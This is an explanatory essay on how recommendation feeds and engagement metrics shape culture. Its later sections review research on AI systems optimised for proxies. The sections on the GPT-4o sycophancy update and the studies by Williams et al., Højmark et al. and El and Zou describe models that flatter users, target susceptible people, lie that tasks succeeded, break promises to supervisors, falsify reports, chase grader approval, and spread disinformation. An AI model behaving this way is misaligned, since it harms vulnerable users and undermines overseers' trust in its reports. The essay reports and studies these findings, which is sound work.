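Some readers of the book think it overrates the influence of software. In *Moderate apocalypses*, a MetaFilter discussion started by chavenet (2025), one commenter objected that Chapman's scenario relies on "an overly-online view of human behavior" and underestimates how adaptable people are. Another complained that Chapman counts recommendation systems, web advertising, corporate behaviour and various social ills as "AI". Such a broad definition makes it hard to say what would improve if companies changed their rankings.

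Chapman has also offered an explanation that doesn't require recommenders. In *Meaningness*, an earlier project, Chapman (2022) argues that the global internet breaks cultures, societies and selves into "tiny brilliant shards" that have lost their context. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Atomization and Identity* connects this with the way news of a terror attack and a picture of an influencer's lunch appear in a single feed. It quotes Chapman as saying that in such a culture, "intensity—shock, novelty, extremes—substitutes for structure". A chronological feed would also mix such posts, though a ranking that rewards strong reactions may favour intensity more.

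A comment at Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter, describes a model of an internet with no recommendation algorithms. People still plausibly end up in isolated groups with strange beliefs, because they can easily publish and find one another. If this is right, changing the ranking would leave much of the problem in place. Complaints about incoherence are also older than the internet. Drossbucket's essay on Chapman's ideas, *A heap of broken images* (2020), takes its title from T. S. Eliot's 1922 poem *The Waste Land*, though it argues that incoherence has since reached new levels.

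### The strange children's videos of 2017

Some content on YouTube was incoherent in a more literal sense. In *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, the artist and writer James Bridle (2017) described a flood of children's videos that seemed to consist of whatever was popular at the time. One had a title beginning "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs Kids Learn Colors". In it, characters from Disney's *Aladdin* swapped heads to the tune of the nursery rhyme "Finger Family". Agnes, a girl from a different film, cried when a head didn't match its body and cheered when it did.

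Bridle explained that when a theme became popular, producers combined it with every other popular theme to appear in search results and autoplay queues. Each added keyword gave a video another chance of being found, whether or not it fitted the others. The result resembles the campaign's three slogans, except that all the themes appear in one video. Bridle reported at least 17 million versions of "Finger Family" on YouTube.

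Human performers did this too. Bounce Patrol Kids, a channel with real actors and almost two million subscribers, published about one professionally made video a week with titles such as "Australian Animals Finger Family Song". Bridle concluded that "even if you're a human, you have to end up impersonating the machine".

Other videos were frightening. In an imitation of the British cartoon *Peppa Pig*, a visit to the dentist turned into something close to torture before Peppa became a series of dancing robots. YouTube closed dozens of channels later that month.

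Bridle's essay is good evidence that many such videos existed, but weak evidence about how many children watched them. Bridle says that bots made and viewed many of the videos, and that nobody could tell where the automation began or ended. The channel behind the *Aladdin* video had only 170 subscribers.

In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) labelled 4,797 videos by hand and trained a classifier to find videos inappropriate for children aged one to five. The classifier flagged 1.1% of 233,337 videos connected with "Elsagate", the scandal over disturbing videos of popular characters, and 0.5% of 154,957 other children's videos.

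The researchers also simulated a toddler clicking on recommendations at random, starting from a search such as "Peppa Pig". The simulated toddler had a 3.5% chance of reaching an inappropriate video within ten clicks. If a real child did this once a day and each day's risk were independent, the chance of reaching at least one such video in a month would be about 66%. So a small share of videos could still reach many children.

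These figures are rough, because the classifier was right only 84.3% of the time and the human labellers agreed only moderately. Papadamou and colleagues also looked for things like violence, sexual hints and frightening scenes rather than incoherence, so a baffling but harmless video could count as suitable. Because they had no comparison feed, they couldn't show how much YouTube's ranking contributed.

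### AI-generated filler

Image generators later made this kind of production much cheaper. In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied more than 100 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The pages' owners seemed to want money or followers rather than political influence. Some sent visitors to websites full of adverts, and others tried to sell products that didn't exist.

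One AI-generated picture received about 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. The feed also showed such pictures to people who didn't follow the pages that posted them, so Facebook's recommender partly explains the pictures' reach. Some of these people didn't realise that the pictures were artificial.

Estimates of how much filler people see depend on what researchers count as filler. In 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and classified 104 of the first 500 short videos it received, or 21%, as low-quality AI-generated content, using its own judgment of what counted as low quality. A new account has no viewing history, so established users may see much more or much less.

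The music service Deezer reported in November 2025 that fully AI-generated tracks made up 34% of its daily uploads but only about 0.5% of listening. It considered up to 70% of that listening fraudulent, meaning that bots played the tracks to generate royalties. A platform can therefore receive a lot of filler that its users rarely hear, so the share of uploads is weak evidence about culture without data on what people watch or hear.

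Platforms have responded in different ways. In July 2025, YouTube clarified that mass-produced, repetitive videos can't earn advertising income, which reduces the reward for making them. In November 2025, TikTok announced a control that lets users ask for less AI-generated content. Meta, however, launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, in September 2025.

Filler doesn't necessarily damage shared meaning. Facebook pictures that merged Christ with crustaceans made no sense, but under the nickname "Shrimp Jesus" they became a joke that many people had in common.

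### The argument that recommendation makes culture uniform

Some critics fear uniformity rather than fragmentation. The writer Kyle Chayka calls the recommendation systems of companies such as Google, Spotify, Netflix and TikTok "Filterworld", according to *The Gate Keepers* (Dublin Review of Books, 2024). In his 2024 book of that name, he argues that these systems flatten culture, so that even coffee shops in distant cities come to look alike.

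Pluralistic, a blog by the writer Cory Doctorow, describes a demonstration by the data scientist Leek of how a recommender that learns from its own choices could lead one option to crowd out the rest. The recommender shows popular options more often, so people pick them more often.

The speed of the collapse depends on how strongly the ranking favours the leader. For example, three cuisines might start with 40%, 35% and 25% of a city's restaurant orders. If an app shows each in proportion to its share, and people order in proportion to what they see, the shares stay the same on average. If the app instead shows each in proportion to the square of its share, the leader has 46% of orders after one round. After four rounds, it has 89% and the least popular cuisine has almost disappeared, even though nobody's taste has changed.

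*Filterworld Is a Confused Critique of Algorithms*, Reason's review of Chayka's book, accuses Chayka of inconsistency for regretting both the loss of a shared "monoculture" and the rise of a new "cultural homogeneity". It argues that the book is an ordinary attack on consumerism and mass culture. In the Sydney Review of Books' *Everything is somehow alike*, the reviewer prefers human recommendations to algorithmic ones but doubts Chayka's faith in human tastemakers, because a bookseller is still trying to sell a book.

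The anthropologist Nick Seaver told Chayka in an interview that "the algorithm" is a way of talking about Facebook's decisions. Crooked Timber's *“The Algorithm” is the only critique of “The Algorithm”* objects that Chayka loses focus one sentence after this remark, saying that the technology itself "is not at issue" and that culture has flattened because people have outgrown algorithmic recommendations. That explanation leaves out the companies' decisions, which can matter a great deal. For example, the restaurant app's owner could stop the collapse by changing one exponent, much as X and Facebook have changed the weights in their formulas.

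### Whether both can be true

If culture becomes more uniform within groups and more divided between them, Reason's charge of inconsistency fails. In *The Hacking of Culture and the Creation of Socio-Technical Debt*, Córdova and Schneier (2024) argue that algorithms have split broad cultural narratives into niche groups "defined by ideology or aesthetics instead of nationality or geography". Two coffee shops on different continents could look the same because their owners follow the same accounts, while neighbors have less in common than before.

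A national average could hide a loss of shared culture between groups. Suppose a country has three equal groups and three songs, and everyone picks a song at random. Any two people have a one-in-three chance of choosing the same song, whether or not they belong to the same group. Then a recommender gives each group a different song. People now always match others in their own group and never match anyone outside it. But two people drawn at random from the whole country still match one time in three, so the national average would not change.

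*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a mild version of this pattern in an experiment on Spotify. Some users received podcast recommendations based on their musical tastes, and others received the podcasts most popular among people of similar age and sex. The personalised recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29%. They made each person's listening about 12% less varied but increased variety across all users by about 6%. Because Spotify assigned people at random, this is good evidence that personalisation can narrow what one person hears while spreading the audience over more material. However, the experiment covered only podcasts over a short period, and it compared personalised recommendations with popular ones, not with no recommendations.

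People can also see the same thing and still lack shared meaning. Drossbucket quotes Chapman's example of "Gangnam Style", a South Korean pop song with 2.9 billion views on YouTube, which may be the only K-pop song most Westerners have heard. Few of them know the genre it belongs to. The "Finger Family" videos are a different kind of example, because they repeat one rhyme millions of times around unrelated images.

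Researchers have rarely measured shared meaning directly. Counting the songs or podcasts people have in common doesn't show whether they understand them the same way. The closest evidence on shared facts is the 2020 Facebook experiment, in which people who saw no reshared posts ended up knowing less about current events. This suggests that viral sharing can also inform people, but the experiment didn't test whether they used words the same way or could follow an opponent's argument.

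*Machine culture*, a paper on how intelligent machines affect culture, divides cultural change into variation, transmission and selection. Most of the evidence on feeds concerns selection, meaning which of the available posts people see. Loss of shared meaning would also involve transmission, because people would have to receive posts without the context needed to understand them. To measure this, researchers could show the same posts to members of different groups every year, ask them what the author meant, and compare their answers. They could then test whether ranking causes any growing gap between the groups' answers by randomly assigning whole communities to different rankings.

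## Why a system optimised for a proxy may come to change its users

Most of the evidence so far concerns particular platforms in particular years, and the companies keep changing their software. Researchers in AI safety have studied the more general problem of what happens when software gets very good at raising a proxy that captures only part of what people want. Some of their results concern things the proxy leaves out, such as accuracy, and others concern the users, whose tastes a system may change because some are easier to satisfy than others.

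### Values that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that people value. People are better off if one attribute rises and the others stay the same. But resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. A designer gives the software a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the software keeps raising the proxy as long as it can.

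They prove that if this process settles down, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the proxy omits accuracy, and accuracy is still above its minimum. The software could then reduce accuracy a little, use the freed resources for something the proxy does count, and score higher, so the process can't have settled yet.

For example, imagine a feed with 100 slots. It can fill each slot with either a gripping but unreliable post or a careful, accurate one. If x slots go to gripping posts, then

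value of time spent = 10√x

value of accuracy = 10√(100 − x)

The square roots mean that each extra slot of one kind adds less than the one before.

| Slots for gripping posts | Value of time spent | Value of accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 89 | 134 |
| 50 | 71 | 71 | 141 |
| 80 | 89 | 45 | 134 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A company that measures only time spent will count every step down this table as an improvement. At first it is right, because the total rises from 134 to 141. After 50 slots the total falls, and it ends well below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in their example of a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. They find it whichever two of the four the proxy includes. A company can therefore come to trust a metric while it is a good guide and keep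 relying on it after it has become misleading.

The loss in the table is limited because the value of accuracy can't fall below zero. A second theorem gives the two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be impossible or bad for people overall, which tends to be true when attributes have diminishing returns. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Accuracy might meet the second condition, since a feed full of false medical advice is worse than an empty one.

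The model assumes that the software optimises its metric as far as possible, and that attributes affect one another only by competing for resources. In real feeds the harm is more limited, because low-quality content can eventually lower usage, as the long tests at Facebook and YouTube showed. Time spent over a year therefore partly reflects quality, even if nobody adds quality to the metric. The theorem is most relevant to harms that don't drive people away, and to tests too short to show people leaving, as with the Bing bug.

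Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that designers can avoid the decline by updating the proxy. The designers reward whichever attributes matter most at the moment, let the software run for a while, and then choose again. This works if the software doesn't waste resources and changes the world only slowly between updates. In the example above, the company would reward time spent until it reached 50 slots and then stop. But to know when to stop, it would need a way to measure accuracy, and it may have left accuracy out because it had no such measure.

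A proxy can also fail by rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight error of this kind can have severe effects. In its example, reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the software must then wait a very long time before trying again. Suppose the goal gives 100 points once every 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 points for every step spent at a halfway stage, the software will score about fifty times as much by staying there as by pursuing the goal. A visit to a website is a halfway stage, because its value depends largely on what the visitor gets from it.

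### Russell's argument about predictable users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that a system built to maximise clicks can get more of them by changing its users. He told the New Statesman that the algorithms learned to raise their reward "by making the user more predictable", whereas their designers had expected them to show people more of what they already liked. Russell adds that people with more extreme preferences are easier to predict, so pushing users towards extremes could bring in more clicks.

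Suppose a user clicks on 20% of the posts in a varied feed. The software could instead begin with 30 partisan posts, of which the user clicks on only 10%. But these posts turn the user into a partisan, who then clicks on 50% of partisan posts. After 30 recommendations, the varied feed has six clicks and the partisan feed has three. After 40, both have eight, and after 100, the varied feed has 20 and the partisan feed has 38.

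Software that maximises total clicks over a long period might take the partisan route, whereas software that chooses each post for its chance of an immediate click never would. Engineers can build the long-term kind with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the most total reward.

Russell argues that there is an incentive to change people wherever doing so would make them click more. He also makes the separate claim that real algorithms have changed people in this way. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the latter "a pretty bold and surprising claim" and asked what supported it.

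### Simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) turned Russell's idea into a definition that researchers can test. The definition compares two versions of the same recommender, one trained normally and one trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on what people want later. If the two versions would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the normally trained one exploits "user tampering". The software doesn't have to intend anything to meet this definition. However, nobody can train a recommender on real people whose tastes are immune to influence, so the definition is easiest to apply in a simulation.

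Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each user received 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, raising their chance of clicking on their own side's articles to as much as 75%.

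The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. It spent the second half collecting clicks on left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed the centrist user mostly centrist articles because it could not polarise that user.

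A much cruder method earned similar rewards by choosing at random for the first ten articles and then sticking with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this concerning, because repeated training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a mostly harmless one worked about as well. The result also suggests that a company in this position could ban the manipulative strategy and lose little.

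*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method meant to help designers spot such effects before releasing a recommender. The method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, and the model predicts what users' preferences would become under a new recommender. The method then compares those predicted preferences with the ones users started with and the ones they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

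The researchers tested this on simulated users who tended to adopt preferences that were convenient, given what they expected the recommender to show them. The table gives the value of what users chose, judged by three sets of preferences:

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
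| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with a penalty for changing users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best by the usual measure, but its users ended up choosing things that had no value by their original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The short-sighted recommender also changed its users, though less.

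The drawback of a penalty like this is that people often change for good reasons. Someone who discovers jazz through a music service has moved away from their original preferences, and would probably not want the service to prevent that. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system shouldn't try to keep people's tastes fixed, and that random recommendations only roughly approximate how people would change without a recommender.

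### How a recommender can change people without planning

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, show how a simple rule that never looks ahead can push people apart. Each user has an opinion x between 0 and 1, and each recommendation r pulls the opinion towards itself:

new x = (1 − α) × old x + α × r

Here α is the strength of the pull. The recommender shows content at r = 1 to users whose opinion is above 0.5, and content at r = 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.1, a user who starts at 0.55 reaches 0.84 after ten recommendations, while one who starts at 0.45 falls to 0.16. The gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.69, although the recommender only matched content to each user's current opinion.

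Showing people some randomly chosen content keeps their opinions away from the extremes. In simulations with 100 users, more random content meant less polarisation but also less engagement.

This trade-off depends on the model's assumption, which De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge, that people engage only with content that matches their opinions. Real users also engage with posts that offend or enrage them, as the angry replies on X showed. If the recommender in the model maximised that kind of engagement, it would show each user the opposite view, and everyone's opinions would move back towards the middle.

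The models also rest on different assumptions about how people respond to what they read. De Pasquale and colleagues assume that people move towards whatever they see, while Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that people who see the other side's articles become more committed to their own side. Experiments on real people have found both reactions. The simulations are therefore good evidence about what optimisation does with a given kind of user, but they are weak evidence about how real users respond.

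A platform can also change its audience by losing part of it. In another example from De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform starts with 495 users from one group and 505 from another. It finds something to recommend to the first group 40% of the time and to the second 50% of the time. Users who get no recommendation leave, and newcomers tend to resemble those who stayed. The first group shrinks to a small minority, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

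### Whether real recommenders steer their users

The strongest reason for doubt is that many deployed rankers don't plan. For example, X's published formula contains no estimate of how a post will affect what the viewer wants next month. De Pasquale and colleagues say that reinforcement learning in recommenders is still largely experimental and not widely deployed. But Kasirzadeh and Evans cite its use at Facebook, and Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta that improved real products. Some platforms have therefore used planning methods, but it isn't publicly known how much of what people see depends on them.

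There is also no public evidence that a recommender has learned to steer its users to increase their later engagement. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Since then, the experiment on X has shown that a ranked feed can change whom people follow and shift some of their opinions, but not that X's feed has these effects because they raise engagement.

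A company could end up with a recommender that changes its users in profitable ways even if none of its software plans ahead. Suppose it tests two rankers that both predict only the next click. One happens to show new users more of the posts that turn casual visitors into devoted fans. After three months, that ranker's users come back more often than the other's, so the company keeps it. The company has then selected for a long-term effect that neither ranker was designed to produce.

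Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this kind of selection with a simple game. In each round, a learner could give up half a point to gain a full point in the next round. The researchers set each learner to maximise only its current score, so it should have kept the half point, as learners trained on their own did.

The researchers then trained many learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to accept the trade scored higher later on, so they were more likely to survive and be copied. As a result, large populations often came to accept the trade, even though each learner was still short-sighted.

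Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with 20 recommenders. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Copying the best recommenders made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. When compared at the same level of accuracy, copying increased the drift above 60% accuracy and reduced it below that. The researchers stress that they built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that copying the best recommenders can make it worse.

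Repeated A/B testing resembles this copying, but its effect is much weaker. The simulated site copied its best recommenders every ten steps, whereas a company chooses among the few versions its engineers have thought of, and most tests end within three months. In the example of the user who becomes a partisan, the company would reject the partisan feed if its test stopped after 30 recommendations, but choose it if the test ran for 100.

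This complicates the case for longer tests. Longer tests can show that a change slowly drives people away, but they also give a version time to improve its metrics by changing its users. Adding a satisfaction survey might not help, because someone who has become a partisan may be quite satisfied with a partisan feed.

One possible remedy is to keep moving users between versions during a test, so that no version benefits from the changes it has caused. Krueger and colleagues tried the equivalent, which they called context swapping, with their learners. It worked in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

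Companies could find out whether their A/B tests favour versions that change users. They would need to measure people's interests before and after each long test, and check whether the winning versions had changed those interests more than the losing ones.

### Selection acting on culture

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI takes over more of the work, including making and spreading culture. They apply the idea of selection to whole cultures, treating ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread, and note that until now these variants could survive and spread only through people.

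This dependence gave some protection. Useful practices, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, tended to spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Practices that badly damaged a community often disappeared when the community failed. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many harmful ideologies survived despite this protection.

They expect AI to weaken it in two ways. Software that creates and selects culture may favour whatever is easy for machines to process and copy. It could also test variants much faster than people can learn to resist the harmful ones. They cite A/B testing and recommendation algorithms as a precedent, saying these have already made content "increasingly addictive". They give no evidence for this. Many tests do select for more use, but people may use something more without being addicted to it.

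Their distinction between attention and welfare is more useful. Today's feeds still depend on human hosts, since a post nobody looks at won't spread. But a post needs only their attention, which it can get without doing them any good.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by the researcher Tom Davidson, offers a reason for optimism. Davidson argues that even if AI produces most culture, people with money will still decide what they want to consume. People harmed by exploitative content will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing. Davidson says this isn't "a knock-down argument".

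User demand works best as a check on harms that are easy to see and that affect some people more than others. A teenager may notice that a friend who gave up an app is sleeping better. But if everyone's beliefs become slightly less accurate, there may be nobody who is visibly better off for others to copy. Demand is also a weaker check if the content shapes it, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture helps determine what people want.

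Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse, when in reality people notice what is happening, argue about it and organise against it. The history of engagement metrics gives this objection some support. Readers seem to have tired of Upworthy's headlines, US states took Meta to court, and Facebook eventually stopped rewarding angry reactions.

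## Chatbots optimised for approval, votes or clicks

A recommender system chooses among posts that people have already written, so it can make a feed angrier only if somebody writes angry posts. A chatbot writes its own replies, so if its developer rewards the replies that users like, training changes the wording directly, without a human writer having to notice what is popular and copy it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

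In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT even told a user who had jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

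OpenAI explained that it trains such a model in stages. It starts with a model that has learned from a huge amount of text, then trains it to imitate a set of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers many prompts. OpenAI scores each answer using several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, much as X and Facebook weight likes and replies.

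The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an invented example, a candid answer to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and user ratings have a weight of w, then

candid answer = 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.9w

The candid answer scores higher until w reaches 0.5, after which the flattering one does. OpenAI believes something similar happened with its update, which also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company thinks that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery.

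Before OpenAI released the update, its engineers made many versions and gave some users the few that scored best for intelligence and safety, in an A/B test, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

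OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's managers therefore had to choose between good numbers and the testers' impressions, and they released a version that experienced testers distrusted, partly because it had increased visits. Facebook had also put visits first when a fall in them led a team to weaken a change that reduced harmful posts.

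Users complained at once. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The second set out new release rules:

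- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if the A/B tests look good and nobody can measure the problem precisely.
- Every release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Testers' impressions count for more, and some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces small updates too, along with their known limitations.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which hasn't disclosed the size of the A/B results or the weights it used. But the employees who talked to the Times agree with it on the main points, including that managers overruled their own testers, an embarrassing detail that OpenAI had little reason to invent.

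### Daily use as a goal

The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them needed hospital treatment and three died. HH can't explain most of these cases, since it was available for less than a week. The cases also don't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it gave no comparable figure for people who don't use chatbots.

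In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, which flattered people less and pushed back against delusions. It also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. Some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

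OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that OpenAI tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Bing used the same reasoning for search, but that reasoning is weaker for a chatbot that people also visit for company or reassurance. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This correlation doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

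Companies that sell chatbot subscriptions are still under pressure to keep people coming back, because users who stop visiting will eventually stop paying. Adverts would add to this pressure by bringing in money for each extra minute of conversation.

### Training on simulated approval

OpenAI's update shows that rewarding approval can produce flattery, but not how far the process could go. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tested this months earlier with simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They then retrained it on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

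| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not hearing about an error | Lie that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience soon afterwards | Leave out the drawbacks |
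| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds. This isn't very surprising by itself, because the researchers had set up users who would reward it. More importantly, when only 2% of users in a version of the first setting were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It also did this when the descriptions didn't mention that a person was gullible.

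A simple calculation shows why training would favour such behaviour. Suppose 60% of users give honest advice a thumbs-up, whether or not they are susceptible, while encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 90% of susceptible users but only 20% of the rest. If 2 users in 100 are susceptible, giving everyone honest advice gets 60 thumbs-up per 100 users, and encouraging everyone gets about 21. Encouraging only the two susceptible users and giving the rest honest advice gets 60.6. An A/B test with about 51,000 ratings in each group could detect this increase, and the change would count as a success, although all of the gain came from misleading vulnerable people.

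Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, but this made little difference even when those examples made up 75% of it. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead nudged people not to book, which is harder to spot.

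No real users took part, and simulated users may reward harm more consistently than people do. The April update did flatter real users, but OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that HH singled out vulnerable people. OpenAI does report that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. Memory could also give a model cues for telling users apart.

### Pleasing the grader

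A model might learn a more general lesson, to do whatever earns a high score from its grader, the process that scores its answers. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves the grader behaves the same as one that serves users. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the two preferences were swapped.

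The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 tests, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more on average, though the increase was small or uncertain in some.

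These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The grader in the documents was also software that scores code rather than users rating answers. If the result carries over to user ratings, a chatbot trained on them could learn to pursue the thumbs-up as a goal separate from helping. It might then give candid answers when it predicted that graders would reward candour, and flatter people otherwise. A feed ranker like X's is simpler, because engineers built it to predict replies and can change what it promotes by changing the weights.

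### Models trained to win customers, votes and readers

A chatbot talks to one person at a time, but companies and campaigns also use language models to write messages for large audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write more appealing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for US candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. Upworthy's editors learned from winning headlines in a similar way, but here the results changed the model directly.

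The table shows results on new items for the more successful of two training methods, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the original model.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
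| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the election statements also became more common, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. One statement praised a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, and a later version added an attack on the "radical progressive left". Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common for both models. All this happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

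The paper's best-known figures make the trade-off look sharper than this. Its summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first number comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Large relative increases can also come from very few messages. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by about 40%, or roughly four more pitches out of 1,024. The strongest case is Qwen on social media, where disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts to 49, although Llama's fell on the same task.

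Deception doesn't seem to have won over the audience either. Llama's sales pitches gained almost six percentage points in win rate, while the share that misrepresented the product rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would explain only a small part of the gain. More likely, training made the pitches more vivid and specific, and some of the added details happened to be false. In one example, "high-quality materials" became a claim that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

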